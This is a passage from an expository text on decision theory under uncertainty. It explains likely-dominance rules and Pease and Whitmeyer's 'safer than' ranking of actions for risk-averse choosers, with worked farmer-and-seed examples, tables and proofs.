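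| Throw it out | Five-egg omelet, good egg wasted (5th) | Five-egg omelet (3rd) |

If the cook thinks the egg is more likely good than rotten, she compares only the outcomes for a good egg. She prefers the bowl to the saucer, and the saucer to throwing the egg out. If she thinks it is more likely rotten, her ranking is reversed. If she has no opinion, she is indifferent among all three. She never prefers the saucer to both alternatives, although it is the obvious precaution for a cook with serious doubts. A cook who is 51% sure that the egg is good would risk the other five eggs to avoid washing a saucer. Dubois and colleagues expect this rule to lead to "many starving days" and a lot of wasted eggs.

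They conclude that likely-dominance rules with transitive strict preference are either very risky or indecisive. If the ranking of states by plausibility is complete, the chooser acts as though the most normal state were the true one. Default reasoning works in the same way, as when people assume that a bird can fly until they learn that it is a penguin. This is useful for drawing provisional conclusions, but dangerous when an exception would do serious harm. If the ranking is incomplete, the chooser can be seen as holding several rankings and preferring one action to another only when it does better under all of them, so she often has no preference. This resembles Bewley's rule for a set of probability distributions. *Qualitative decision theory* (2002) describes the same two faults and compares them to similar difficulties in voting theory.

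Dubois and Prade had also developed a more cautious rule, based on maximin. The chooser gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and each state a degree of implausibility on the same scale. For each state, she takes the higher of the two numbers, and the lowest of these across all states is the action's score. This makes a terrible outcome count for less the more implausible its state is.

Suppose the cook's six outcomes have utilities 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, from best to worst. If a good egg and a rotten egg are both fully plausible, the bowl scores 0, the saucer 0.4 and throwing the egg out 0.2, so she uses the saucer. If she rates a rotten egg 0.9 implausible, the bowl scores 0.9 and the saucer 0.8, so she uses the bowl. That choice compares 0.9 of implausibility with 0.8 of utility, so she has to measure both on one scale. Fargier and Perny give an example in which changing the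 utilities without changing their order reverses the choice.

The cautious rule can also give clearly different actions the same score. At an implausibility of 0.5, for example, the bowl and the saucer both score 0.5. Dubois and Fargier's later survey, *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, lists this as a fault of rules that avoid numbers, along with indecision and rashness.

Fargier and Perny suggested another repair, which gives up ordinal invariance and compares each action with a benchmark. Suppose the farmer needs 30 to pay her debts. Hardy seed covers them in every year, but high-yield seed doesn't in a dry year, so she sows hardy seed. She ranks the seeds by comparing the events in which each one covers her debts, so her ranking of seeds is transitive as long as her comparison of events is. But the choice can depend on the benchmark. If she needed 80, only high-yield seed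 could ever pay enough, and she would sow that instead.

### Only three sizes of difference

Ordinal invariance fixes the form of the rule, but Bouyssou and Pirlot thought it too specific to likely dominance to show how the rule relates to expected utility. They started from a more general model that includes both. In it, a person likes *a* at least as much as *b* when

F(p(a₁, b₁), p(a₂, b₂), …, p(aₙ, bₙ)) ≥ 0

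Here a₁ and b₁ are the outcomes of the two actions in state 1, and so on. The function *p* measures how much better one outcome is than another, with p(x, y) = −p(y, x). *F* combines these differences into an overall comparison, and never falls when one of them rises. In expected utility, p(x, y) is u(x) − u(y), and *F* multiplies each difference by the probability of its state and adds the results.

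The likely-dominance rule is the special case in which *p* takes only three values: one positive, one zero and one negative. Bouyssou and Pirlot prove this with four conditions on preferences. Two ensure that the person can order differences between outcomes consistently, whichever state they occur in. The other two ensure that she distinguishes at most three kinds of difference. Given a minor technical requirement, her preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when they follow a likely-dominance rule. None of the conditions involves transitivity. The cycles therefore result from how coarsely the rule measures differences, and someone who accepts cycles would still have to accept the coarseness.

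This form of the rule covers many kinds of chooser. As in Fargier and Perny's version, a person may be unable to say which of two events is likelier, and so not rank the actions. She may also treat two payoffs as equal when they are too close to tell apart. If the farmer ignores differences of less than 10, she is indifferent between the hardy seed and the improved seed, which pays 5 more in a normal year. Or she may prefer an action only if the probability that it does better exceeds the probability that it does worse by more than 1/4. With four equally likely states, she would then not prefer an action that pays more in one state and the same in the others, however much more it pays.

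### When the wet-year payoff rises to 1,000

The farmer's original condition multiplied the probability of each extreme year by the utility the better seed would add that year. The likely-dominance rule replaces both gains with 1, leaving only p(dry) ≥ p(wet). If dry, normal and wet years have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, both seeds average 49 and the rule favours hardy seed. A risk-averse farmer would also choose hardy seed, so the rule's advice is sensible for this table.

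Now suppose a new buyer pays so much after a wet harvest that high-yield seed brings in 1,000 instead of 100. Its average payoff rises to 319, while hardy seed still averages 49. A risk-neutral farmer would sow high-yield seed if the odds of wet to dry were above about 0.03. The threshold is about 0.13 for a farmer with square-root utility and 0.49 for one with logarithmic utility. The actual odds are 0.75, so all three would sow high-yield seed. A farmer following the likely-dominance rule still sows hardy seed, because a dry year is likelier than a wet one.

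The error can also go the other way. Suppose high-yield seed brings in only 61 in a wet year, and the probabilities are 0.3 for dry, 0.35 for normal and 0.35 for wet. If she follows the rule, she sows high-yield seed, risking a loss of 30 in a dry year for a gain of 1 in a wet one. A timid farmer and a reckless one with the same beliefs must make the same choice, because the rule ignores attitudes to risk, which depend on how payoffs compare across states as well as within them. Both would switch seeds at the point where wet and dry years are equally likely, whether high-yield seed brought in 61 or 1,000 in a wet year.

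## The "safer than" ranking and why it works, 2023 to 2026

The likely-dominance rule ranks seeds the same way for a timid farmer and a reckless one, because it ignores how much each seed pays. The single-crossing theorem distinguishes between the two farmers, but it requires fixed probabilities. Marilyn Pease and Mark Whitmeyer's "safer than" ranking also compares more and less risk-averse people, but without fixed probabilities. They first circulated it in 2023 as *Safety, in Numbers*, and the February 2026 version is titled *Playing It Safe*.

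Pease and Whitmeyer compare two actions, *a* and *b*, neither of which dominates the other. The belief set of *a* over *b* contains every belief at which the chooser likes *a* at least as much as *b*. Suppose she becomes more risk averse, so that her utility function changes from *u* to φ(*u*) for some increasing concave φ, while the payoffs stay the same. Action *a* is *safer than* action *b* if this change never removes a belief from the set, whatever increasing function *u* she starts with and whatever φ changes it.

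For the farmer, we can follow the change through the wet-to-dry odds up to which she still sows hardy seed:

| Utility function | Gain from hardy seed in a dry year | Gain from high-yield seed in a wet year | Highest wet-to-dry odds at which she sows hardy seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money itself | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Square root | 3.16 | 2.25 | 1.40 |
| Logarithm | 1.39 | 0.51 | 2.71 |

The farmer in each row is more risk averse than the one above, and each belief set contains the one before. If a wet year is as likely as a dry one, the risk-neutral farmer sows high-yield seed and the other two sow hardy seed. Three utility functions don't prove that the pattern holds for all the others, and nobody can check infinitely many functions one by one. A theorem by Pease and Whitmeyer replaces this check with a few comparisons between payoffs.

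### The test

Action *a* is safer than action *b* exactly when, for every *a*-better state *s* and every *b*-better state *t*,

b(t) ≥ a(s) and a(t) ≥ b(s)

In the farmer's table, *s* is the dry year and *t* is the wet one. High-yield seed pays 100 in a wet year, more than the 40 hardy seed pays in a dry one. Hardy seed pays 60 in a wet year, more than the 10 high-yield seed pays in a dry one. Both inequalities hold, so hardy seed is safer. The test leaves out the normal year because both seeds pay the same in it.

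*On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (2026), which applies the ranking to bidding, explains the inequalities in terms of right and wrong choices. A farmer who sows hardy seed, the safer action *a*, has chosen rightly if the year is dry and wrongly if it is wet. The inequality a(t) ≥ b(s) means that she gets at least as much from wrongly choosing *a* as from wrongly choosing *b*, here 60 against 10. The inequality b(t) ≥ a(s) means that she gets no more from rightly choosing *a* than from rightly choosing *b*, here 40 against 100.

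These are the amounts she ends up with, not her regrets. The minimax regret rule favours high-yield seed, even though that seed leaves her with 10 when it does badly.

The two inequalities mean that both of *a*'s payoffs in the pair of states lie between *b*'s two payoffs. In the farmer's case, 40 and 60 lie between 10 and 100. The order of *a*'s payoffs does not matter, so an action that paid 60 in a dry year and 40 in a wet one would also satisfy the inequalities.

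The test uses only the order of the payoffs. If we replaced every amount in the table with its logarithm, or any other increasing function of it, the inequalities would stay the same. This is why the theorem holds for any starting utility function, including that of a person who enjoys gambling.

### The proof for two states

Suppose only *s* and *t* are possible, and let *q* be the probability of *t*. Write G for the utility that *a* adds in state *s*, which is u(a(s)) − u(b(s)), and H for the utility that *b* adds in state *t*, which is u(b(t)) − u(a(t)). Both are positive. The chooser likes *a* at least as much as *b* when (1 − q) × G is at least q × H, which we can rearrange to

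q ≤ G / (G + H)

The right-hand side is her indifference belief. It is 30/70, or about 0.43, for the risk-neutral farmer and 0.58 for the square-root farmer.

When her utility changes to φ(*u*), the two gains change to G′ and H′. Her indifference belief rises, or at least does not fall, exactly when

G′/G ≥ H′/H

Each side of this inequality is an average slope. G′ is the amount by which φ rises between u(b(s)) and u(a(s)), and G is the distance between those two points, so G′/G is the average slope of φ over that stretch. H′/H is the average slope of φ between u(a(t)) and u(b(t)). The inequality therefore holds if φ is at least as steep, on average, over the first stretch as over the second. When φ changes money to its square root, the slope from 10 to 40 is 3.16/30, or 0.105, and the slope from 60 to 100 is 2.25/40, or 0.056. The farmer's odds threshold is multiplied by the ratio of the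 two slopes, which raises it from 0.75 to 1.40.

The general case follows from the *three-chord lemma*, a fact about concave functions. For any three points x < y < z, the line on the graph from x to y has at least as large a slope as the line from x to z, which has at least as large a slope as the line from y to z. This is because a concave function's slope never increases, and the slope of the long line is a weighted average of the slopes of the two short ones.

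The long stretch runs from u(b(s)) to u(b(t)). The stretch from u(b(s)) to u(a(s)) begins at the same point and ends no later, because a(s) is at most b(t), so by the lemma φ is at least as steep there as over the long stretch. The stretch from u(a(t)) to u(b(t)) ends at the same point as the long one and begins no earlier, because a(t) is at least b(s), so by the lemma φ is at most as steep there. Together these comparisons, which use each half of the test once, give G′/G ≥ H′/H. For the farmer, the slopes over the first, long and second stretches are 0.105, 0.076 and 0.056.

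The argument still holds if the two short stretches overlap. If an action paid 60 in a dry year and 50 in a wet one, while high-yield seed paid 10 and 100, the stretches would run from 10 to 60 and from 50 to 100. The square root has a higher average slope over the lower stretch (0.092) than over the upper one (0.059).

### Why checking pairs of states is enough

With three or more states, a belief can spread probability over all of them, and the chooser has no single indifference belief. The proof handles this by considering only the corners of her belief set, the beliefs that are not mixtures of other beliefs in the set. For the farmer, the set is a triangle cut by a straight line, so its corners are easy to see. In general, we can find the corners by ruling out every other belief.

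Suppose she strictly prefers *a* at some belief that gives positive probability to two or more states. Then we can shift a tiny amount of probability between two of these states, in either direction, without changing her preference. The original belief lies halfway between the two shifted ones, so it isn't a corner. Next, suppose she is indifferent at a belief that gives positive probability to three or more states. We can adjust at least three probabilities, and only two conditions must hold, that the probabilities add up to one and that she stays indifferent. We can therefore move the belief a little in some direction and in its opposite, so it isn't a corner either.

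What remains is certainty of a single state, or indifference at a belief that involves only two. Certainty of a state belongs to the belief set if the state is *a*-better or a tie. Indifference between two states requires either one *a*-better and one *b*-better state, or two ties. In the case of two ties she is indifferent at every mixture of them, so the belief is again halfway between two others. The corners are therefore

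- certainty of an *a*-better state,
- certainty of a tied state, and
- for each pair of one *a*-better and one *b*-better state, the indifference belief on that pair alone.

Every belief in the set is a mixture of these corners. For example, a farmer who puts 0.6 on dry, 0.2 on normal and 0.2 on wet is mixing certainty of a dry year with weight 1/3, certainty of a normal year with weight 1/5, and the risk-neutral indifference belief (4/7 dry, 3/7 wet) with weight 7/15.

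When the chooser becomes more risk averse, she still likes *a* at least as much as the alternative at every corner of her old set. If she is certain of a state where *a* pays more, she still prefers *a*, because more money is still better. If she is certain of a tie, she is still indifferent. At the indifference belief on a pair of states, the two-state proof applies. She therefore likes *a* at least as much at every mixture of the corners, because the expected advantage of *a* at a mixture is the weighted average of its advantages at the corners. For the square-root farmer, the advantage of hardy seed is 3.16 at the dry corner, zero at the normal one and 0.84 at the indifference corner. With the weights above, that averages to 1.45 at the belief of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

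Ties also matter at this step of the proof. An earlier draft assumed that the two actions never pay the same, and the 2026 version adds certainty of a tied state to the list of corners. Since that corner cannot move, the amount paid in a tie has no effect on the ranking. The hailstorm that leaves the farmer with 5 whichever seed she has sown upset the maximin rule, but hardy seed remains safer with or without it, and with or without a windfall of 10,000 paid to every farmer in some other state. The step relies on expected utility, in particular on Savage's P2. The theorem does not cover someone with Allais's preferences, who may care about what a tied state pays.

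If there are infinitely many states, Pease and Whitmeyer assume that payoffs vary continuously across states. They then use the Krein–Milman theorem to recover the whole belief set from mixtures of its corners and the limits of those mixtures.

With many states the list of pairs is long, but only four numbers matter. Suppose the farmer's almanac distinguishes five kinds of year:

| | Severe drought | Mild drought | Normal | Wet | Very wet |
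|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy seed | 25 | 45 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| High-yield seed | 5 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 80 |

Hardy seed does better in the droughts, where the most it pays is 45 and the most high-yield seed pays is 30. High-yield seed does better in the two wet kinds of year, where the least it pays is 80 and the least hardy seed pays is 55. Since 80 is at least 45 and 55 is at least 30, the test holds for all four pairs at once, and hardy seed is safer. The threshold odds for each pair, for a risk-neutral farmer and then for one with square-root utility, rise as they should:

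| | Wet | Very wet |
|---|---|---|
| Severe drought | 0.50 to 1.23 | 0.80 to 1.81 |
| Mild drought | 0.38 to 0.55 | 0.60 to 0.81 |

Because the test depends only on these extremes and assigns no weights to the states, dividing a state into two with the same payoffs cannot change the ranking. The equal-weights rule fails here, since splitting the dry year changed the farmer's choice of seed.

### Why the test cannot be relaxed

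An action that passes the test is safer. To show that no other action is, suppose the test fails for some pair of states. We need only one chooser whose belief set loses a belief when she becomes more risk averse. We can start with a risk-neutral farmer who considers only those two states possible, then make her more risk averse by giving her a *kinked* utility function, which rises by 1 for each unit of money up to some amount and by only 0.1 for each unit beyond it. She now needs a certain sum, perhaps to repay a loan, and has little use for more.

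The test can fail because choosing *a* wrongly leaves her with less than choosing *b* wrongly. Suppose a fungus attacks hardy seed in wet years, cutting its payoff from 60 to 5. The risk-neutral farmer gains 30 from hardy seed in a dry year and 95 from high-yield seed in a wet one, so she sows hardy seed at wet-to-dry odds of up to 30/95, or 0.32. Put the kink at 10, the payoff of high-yield seed in a dry year. The gain from hardy seed in a dry year lies entirely above the kink, so it shrinks from 30 to 3. The gain from high-yield seed in a wet year shrinks proportionally less, from 95 to 14, because the part between 5 and 10 lies below the kink and keeps its full value. The threshold drops to 3/14, or 0.21, so at odds of 0.25 the more risk-averse farmer sows high-yield seed while the risk-neutral one sows hardy seed.

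Anyone who tried only the more familiar utility functions would have missed this and concluded that hardy seed was safer, because with the same payoffs the threshold is 0.41 for square-root utility and 0.46 for logarithmic utility.

The other possible failure is that *a* pays more when it is the right choice than *b* does when *b* is. In an example from Pease and Whitmeyer, *a* pays 5 in its better state and 3 in the other, while *b* pays 1 and 4. The odds threshold for a risk-neutral person is 4, because choosing *a* adds 4 in its better state and choosing *b* adds 1 in the other. This time the kink is at 4, the amount *b* pays when it is the right choice. *b*'s gain lies entirely below the kink and stays at 1. The last unit of *a*'s gain lies above the kink and counts for only 0.1, so *a*'s gain falls to 3.1 and the threshold also falls to 3.1.

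In that example, *a*'s two payoffs differ by 2 and *b*'s by 3, yet *a* is not safer than *b*. When there are only two states, a safer action always has the narrower spread, but a narrower spread doesn't guarantee that an action is safer, because the position of the payoffs also matters.

The same construction works for any numbers. The kink is at b(s) when a(t) is too low and at b(t) when a(s) is too high. Any slope between 0 and 1 beyond the kink would work in place of 0.1.

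### Single crossing at every belief

The theorem also links the ranking to the older theory of lotteries. An action is safer than another exactly when, at every belief, its lottery's cumulative distribution single-crosses the other's from below. If the crossing holds at every belief, applying the single-crossing theorem to each one shows that more risk aversion can never remove a belief from the set where the action is preferred. The converse requires showing that the pairwise test produces the crossing at every belief.

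For any amount of money *v*, compare the chance that each action pays *v* or less. States where both pay more than *v*, or both pay *v* or less, contribute equally to the two chances. So *b*'s curve minus *a*'s curve at *v* equals

(probability that *b* pays at most *v* while *a* pays more) − (probability that *a* pays at most *v* while *b* pays more)

Only *a*-better states can contribute to the left-hand term, and only *b*-better states to the right-hand one. Tied states contribute to neither, so they drop out.

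As *v* rises from the bottom of the scale, the right-hand term is zero as long as *v* is below all of *a*'s payoffs in *b*-better states, so *b*'s curve is at least as high as *a*'s. Once *v* has reached all of *a*'s payoffs in *a*-better states, the left-hand term is zero, so *a*'s curve is at least as high as *b*'s. Both terms may be positive in a range in between. In that range, the test guarantees that *v* has passed all of *b*'s payoffs in *a*-better states and has not reached any of *b*'s payoffs in *b*-better states. As *v* rises through the range, the left-hand term can only lose states and the right-hand term can only gain them, so the difference cannot increase. It therefore changes sign at most once, from positive to negative.

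The seed merchant no longer has to check the farmer's curves, which required knowing her belief. Comparing 100 with 40 and 60 with 10 answers the question for every customer.

Pease and Whitmeyer prove a fourth equivalent condition, which uses stochastic dominance. Hardy seed is safer than high-yield seed exactly when, at every belief that gives hardy seed at least as high an average payoff, its lottery first-order dominates some third lottery that second-order dominates high-yield seed's. If the two averages are equal, hardy seed's lottery second-order dominates high-yield seed's directly.

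At probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, hardy seed averages 46 and high-yield seed 36. The third lottery can be hardy seed with a flat fee of 10, which pays 30, 40 or 50 and also averages 36. Anyone who likes money prefers hardy seed without the fee to hardy seed with it. Anyone who is also risk averse likes hardy seed with the fee at least as much as high-yield seed, because the running total of the difference between their cumulative distributions is never negative. It rises to 12 at a payoff of 30, falls to 10 at 50 and reaches zero at 100.

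The dominance version implies the pairwise test. Under a belief that involves only one *a*-better and one *b*-better state and gives both actions the same average payoff, each action is a lottery with at most two prizes. One such lottery can second-order dominate another with the same average only if its prizes lie between the other's, which is what the pairwise test requires.

### A ratio that must not rise

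A result from another part of economics gives a different view of the same proof. In 2012, John Quah and Bruno Strulovici studied when a weighted average of single-crossing functions is also single-crossing. They called a function single-crossing if, as its input rises, it never drops below zero after reaching zero or more, and stays positive once it is positive. The function crosses zero along whatever scale the input has, whereas the other kind of single crossing is between two curves along a scale of money. They found that the average of several single-crossing functions need not be single-crossing.

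Here the quantity is risk aversion, which increases down the list of farmers. Going down the list, the utility that hardy seed adds over high-yield seed is 30, 3.16 and 1.39 in a dry year; −40, −2.25 and −0.51 in a wet year; and always zero in a normal year. None of these three functions changes sign. A farmer's overall preference for hardy seed is their average, weighted by her probabilities for each kind of year. If every such average is single-crossing in risk aversion, then a farmer who likes hardy seed at least as much as high-yield seed will still do so if she becomes more risk averse.

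Quah and Strulovici's condition for this, *signed-ratio monotonicity*, requires that whenever two functions have opposite signs, the size of the negative one divided by the positive one never rises as the quantity rises. For the wet and dry years, the ratio is 1.33 for the risk-neutral farmer, 0.71 for the square-root farmer and 0.37 for the logarithmic one. These are the reciprocals of the threshold odds in the first table. The condition involves two functions at a time for the same reason that the corners of a belief set involve at most two states.

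Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, show that the standard comparison between people has the same structure. Given an ordered family of utility functions and a sure outcome *y*, each other outcome *x* defines a function of position in the family, equal to the utility of *y* minus the utility of *x*. The members of the family become steadily more risk averse, in Yaari's sense, exactly when, for each choice of *y*, these functions are all single-crossing and together satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity. They give two proofs, one using Quah and Strulovici's theorem and the other using Pratt's.

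The ratio in that case involves three outcomes, a worse one *x*, the sure one *y* and a better one *z*:

[u(z) − u(y)] / [u(y) − u(x)]

With payoffs of 10, 40 and 100, the ratio gives the highest odds of losing to winning at which a farmer would give up a sure 40 for a gamble between 10 and 100. Hardy seed does not pay a sure amount, so its ratio involves four payoffs, two for each seed. With three payoffs in order, more risk aversion never raises the ratio. With four, this holds for every increase in risk aversion only if the safer action's payoffs lie between the other action's, as the kinked functions above showed.

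### Sure payoffs

Suppose a neighbour offers to rent the farmer's field for 45, whatever the weather. Compared with high-yield seed, the rent is better in a dry year and worse in the other two. High-yield seed pays 10 when it is the wrong choice and 50 or 100 when it is the right one, while the rent pays 45 either way. The rent is therefore safer than high-yield seed. By the same reasoning, it is safer than hardy seed, which pays 40 when wrong and 50 or 60 when right.

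A sure amount *c* is safer than any action *b*, provided neither dominates the other. Action *b* pays less than *c* in states where *c* is better and more than *c* in states where *b* is better. Both inequalities of the test therefore hold strictly, so *b* cannot also be safer than *c*.

Any sensible definition of safety should give this answer, which also connects the ranking to Yaari's definition of risk aversion. Pease and Whitmeyer point out that we can replace the sure amount in that definition with any safer action. One person is less risk averse than another if, given the same belief, she is willing to pick an action over a safer one whenever the other person is. We can then learn something about a farmer's attitude to risk from her choice between hardy and high-yield seed, even though both are gambles.

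### Safer is not better

A sure rent of 11 is also safer than high-yield seed. It pays 1 more in a dry year, 39 less in a normal one and 89 less in a wet one. If normal years never happen, a risk-neutral farmer accepts the rent only if a dry year is at least 89 times as likely as a wet one. The figure is about 43 for a farmer with square-root utility and about 23 for one with logarithmic utility. The rent becomes more attractive as risk aversion increases, as the theorem requires, but it remains a bad offer for almost anyone. A rent of 99 would also be safer than high-yield seed, and almost everyone would take it. Both rents rank as safer because the ranking describes how preferences respond to risk aversion, not how strong they were to begin with.

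So the farmer still needs a belief to choose her seed. The ranking lets her, or the merchant, infer one person's choice from another's. If a risk-neutral farmer with a given belief would sow hardy seed, so would every risk-averse farmer who shares it. If a farmer with square-root utility would sow high-yield seed, so would anyone less risk averse with the same belief. But if the merchant knows only that a risk-neutral farmer would sow high-yield seed, he can't tell what a more risk-averse one would do.

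The ranking also sets no limit on how cautious it is reasonable to be. With the utility function 1 − e^(−x/10), which is more risk averse than the logarithm over the farmer's range of payoffs, she sows hardy seed unless a wet year is more than about 144 times as likely as a dry one. As her risk aversion grows without limit, she behaves more and more like the maximin farmer, who sows hardy seed however likely a wet year is. That might be too cautious for a farm that can survive a bad year.

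The definition also compares only two actions at a time, and a third can become worth choosing as risk aversion grows. In 2016 Pierpaolo Battigalli and three co-authors, and separately Jonathan Weinstein, proved that when a chooser becomes more risk averse, every action that was best under some belief is still best under some belief, and actions that were never best may become so. Suppose the merchant sells a mixed seed that pays 25, 50 and 75. A risk-neutral farmer never prefers it to both of the others, because their payoffs average 25, 50 and 80. But if normal years never happen and a wet year has probability 0.73, a farmer with logarithmic utility gets an expected utility of 4.02 from the mixed seed, against 3.98 from either of the other two.

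A merchant who makes hardy seed safer to sell more of it can lose customers, as Pease and Whitmeyer show in their work on making an action attractive. Suppose a farmer values each unit of money fully up to 60 and at a tenth beyond that, and thinks a wet year has probability 0.8 and a dry one 0.2. She scores hardy seed at 56 and high-yield seed at 53.2, so she buys hardy seed. If the merchant replaces hardy seed with a variety that pays 50 every year, the new variety is safer than hardy seed, but she scores it at 50 and buys high-yield seed instead.

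To be certain of keeping every risk-averse customer who preferred hardy to high-yield seed, whatever probabilities she assigns to the states, the merchant must instead offer a variety that meets two conditions. It must pay more than high-yield seed in a dry year, and it must pay at least as much in every state as some fixed blend of the two existing seeds. An equal blend pays 25, 50 and 80, and the same farmer scores it at 54.6, still above high-yield seed. The blend is riskier than hardy seed, but it keeps her as a customer because it retains some of high-yield seed's appeal and some of hardy seed's advantage in a dry year.

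### Money in a wet year and money in a dry one

The test compares one seed's payoff in a wet year with the other's in a dry year, which the likely-dominance rule does not require. As a result, the ranking can change even when the difference between the seeds' payoffs in each kind of year stays the same.

For example, the government's subsidy of 100 after any year that is not wet changes the payoffs to 140, 150 and 60 for hardy seed and 110, 150 and 100 for high-yield seed. If the farmer wrongly chooses hardy seed, she now gets 60, and if she wrongly chooses high-yield seed, she gets 110. When each seed is the right choice, hardy seed pays 140 and high-yield seed pays 100. High-yield seed is now the safer of the two, because the subsidy has made the wet year the bad one and high-yield seed does better in it. The risk-neutral farmer's threshold is still 0.75, but the square-root farmer's has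 fallen from 1.40 to 0.60.

The payoffs should therefore include everything the farmer will have at the end of the year. A table listing only what each seed earns would give the wrong ranking whenever her other income depended on the weather.

The theorem also assumes that a given sum is worth the same in every state. Suppose that in wet years floods cut the roads and everything costs ten times as much. Her wet-year payoffs of 60 and 100 then buy what 6 and 10 would buy in a dry year. High-yield seed gives her a standard of living of 10 in both kinds of year, while hardy seed gives her 40 in dry years and 6 in wet years, so high-yield seed is safer. The theorem applies to the table once she corrects it for prices. It does not apply if no correction to the payoffs can remove the difference between states, as when an illness changes how much she enjoys spending money.

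This is because the two-state proof compares the slope of φ over a stretch that belongs to the dry year with its slope over a stretch that belongs to the wet one. If the two years had different utility functions, those slopes need not be related. Other results, which need comparisons only within a state, still hold. Whitmeyer (2025), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, asks what follows when a person turns down a bet, at one level of wealth or at many. The economist Matthew Rabin had shown in 2000 that, if the probabilities are given, someone who refuses small bets at every level of wealth must also refuse extremely favourable large ones. Whitmeyer lets the person form her own probabilities and lets her utility function differ from state to state.

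Much less follows in that case. Suppose she refuses a bet that wins 11 in one state and loses 10 in the other. She must then refuse any bet on the same event that loses at least 10 and whose ratio of winnings to losses is no higher. For example, she must refuse a bet that wins 22 and loses 20, but she need not refuse one that wins 23 and loses 20. She may even accept a bet that wins 5 and loses 5, although its ratio is lower than that of the bet she refused. The payoffs of 5 and −5 lie between 11 and −10, so the small bet is safer than the large one, and a sufficiently risk-averse person who is fairly confident of winning will accept it and refuse the other. Whitmeyer proves the forced refusals with the three-chord lemma, by comparing a longer and a shorter stretch of the *same* state's utility function that both begin or end at her current wealth.

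## Where "safer than" cannot rank actions, and where it ranks them all

The safety test ranks two actions only if every pair of states gives the same result. Hardy seed is safer with the farmer's original payoffs, but not once the fungus cuts its wet-year payoff to 5. High-yield seed is not safer either, because it pays 100 when it is the right choice, while hardy seed pays 40 when hardy seed is the right choice.

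### No single effect of risk aversion

After the fungus, greater risk aversion can raise or lower the farmer's odds limit for hardy seed. The limit is 0.32 under risk neutrality, 0.41 with square-root utility, and 0.21 with the utility function that bends at 10.

The direction can also change for one farmer as she becomes steadily more cautious. Take the utility function 1 − e^(−x/c), which becomes more risk averse as *c* falls:

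| Utility function | Highest wet-to-dry odds at which she sows hardy seed |
|---|---|
| Money itself | 0.32 |
| *c* = 100 | 0.40 |
| *c* = 50 | 0.48 |
| *c* = 20 | 0.61 |
| *c* = 10 | 0.58 |
| *c* = 5 | 0.37 |
| *c* = 2 | 0.08 |

If a wet year is half as likely as a dry one, she sows high-yield seed at *c* = 50, hardy seed at *c* = 20 and high-yield seed again at *c* = 5. Mild risk aversion mostly reduces the value of the 100 that high-yield seed might bring. Severe risk aversion makes her focus on the worst payoffs, and after the fungus the worst payoff is better with high-yield seed. Before the fungus, high-yield seed had both the highest payoff and the lowest, so both effects favoured hardy seed.

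With two states and no equal payoffs, neither action is safer than the other exactly when one state contains both the highest and the lowest of the four payoffs. Here the wet year has both, 100 and 5, and the dry-year payoffs of 10 and 40 lie between them. If *a* is better in one state and *b* in the other, the four payoffs can come in six possible orders. In two of them *a* is safer, in two *b* is safer, and in the other two neither is.

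The merchant can't tell how caution changes a customer's choice, but he can still predict that choice if he knows she thinks a wet year at least as likely as a dry one. The range from 5 to 100 contains the range from 10 to 40, so for anyone who prefers more money to less, high-yield seed adds more utility in a wet year than hardy seed adds in a dry one. Such a customer will therefore sow high-yield seed.

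A ranking can also fail when each action is safer for a different pair of states. When floods were possible, hardy seed paid 5 after a flood and high-yield seed paid 30. Hardy seed is safer when comparing dry and wet years, but high-yield seed is safer when comparing dry years and floods, since its payoffs of 10 and 30 lie between hardy seed's 5 and 40. As the farmer goes from risk neutrality to square-root utility, hardy seed's odds limit against a wet year rises from 0.75 to 1.40, while its limit against a flood falls from 1.20 to 0.98, so her belief set gains some beliefs and loses others.

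### Safer than safer is not always safer

One might hope to rank a long list of actions by comparing neighbours. Pease and Whitmeyer point out that the relation is not transitive, so this can fail. Consider three actions:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| *y* | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| *z* | 10 | 2 | 40 |

Actions *x* and *y* differ only in states 1 and 2, where *x*'s payoffs of 20 and 12 lie between *y*'s 10 and 30, so *x* is safer than *y*. Actions *y* and *z* differ only in states 2 and 3, where *y*'s payoffs of 30 and 5 lie between *z*'s 2 and 40, so *y* is safer than *z*. But *x* is not safer than *z*, because in states 1 and 3 *x* pays 20 and 5 while *z* pays 10 and 40, and 5 is not between 10 and 40.

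The two ties hid this. The test of *x* against *y* ignores the 5 that both pay in state 3, and the test of *y* against *z* ignores the 10 that both pay in state 1. *x* and *z* tie in neither state, so the test of *x* against *z* compares the 5 with the 10, and the 5 is too low to pass.

Suppose state 2 is impossible. A risk-neutral chooser then prefers *x* to *z* as long as the odds of state 3 to state 1 are below 0.29. The limit is 0.32 with square-root utility and only 0.125 with the utility function that bends at 10. At odds of 0.2, the chooser with the bent utility function takes *z* and the other two take *x*. Comparing *x* and *z* through *y* does not help, because *y* never pays more than either when state 2 is impossible.

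*z* is not safer than *x* either, so the actions do not form a cycle like the ones the likely-dominance rule can produce. But a merchant who has compared *x* with *y* and *y* with *z* still has to compare *x* with *z*.

### When every pair has a ranking

The gaps disappear in a *monotone decision problem*, which meets two conditions:

- The states run from worse to better, and no action pays less in a better state.
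- The actions run from lower to higher, and if a higher action pays at least as much as a lower one in some state, it also does so in every better state.

Pease and Whitmeyer prove that in such a problem, of two actions where neither dominates, the lower is always the safer. Let *a* be the lower action and *b* the higher. By the second condition, each state where *a* pays more is worse than each state where *b* does. Let *s* be a state of the first kind and *t* one of the second. Payoffs do not fall as states improve, so a(t) is at least a(s). Therefore

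b(t) > a(t) ≥ a(s) and a(t) ≥ a(s) > b(s)

These two chains contain both halves of the test. Every pair of actions has a ranking and the ranking follows the order of the actions, so it is also transitive.

The farmer's original problem is monotone if the years are ordered from dry to wet. From lowest to highest, the actions are the neighbour's sure rent of 45, hardy seed, the mixed seed that pays 25, 50 and 75, and high-yield seed. Each is safer than all those after it.

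Many economic choices have this form, including how many workers a firm hires and how much an investor puts into a risky asset. Suppose the farmer starts with 100 and must decide how many extra fields to plant, each of which loses 5 in a dry year, earns 2 in a normal one and earns 15 in a wet one:

| | Dry year | Normal year | Wet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra fields | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 extra fields | 80 | 108 | 160 |
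| 8 extra fields | 60 | 116 | 220 |

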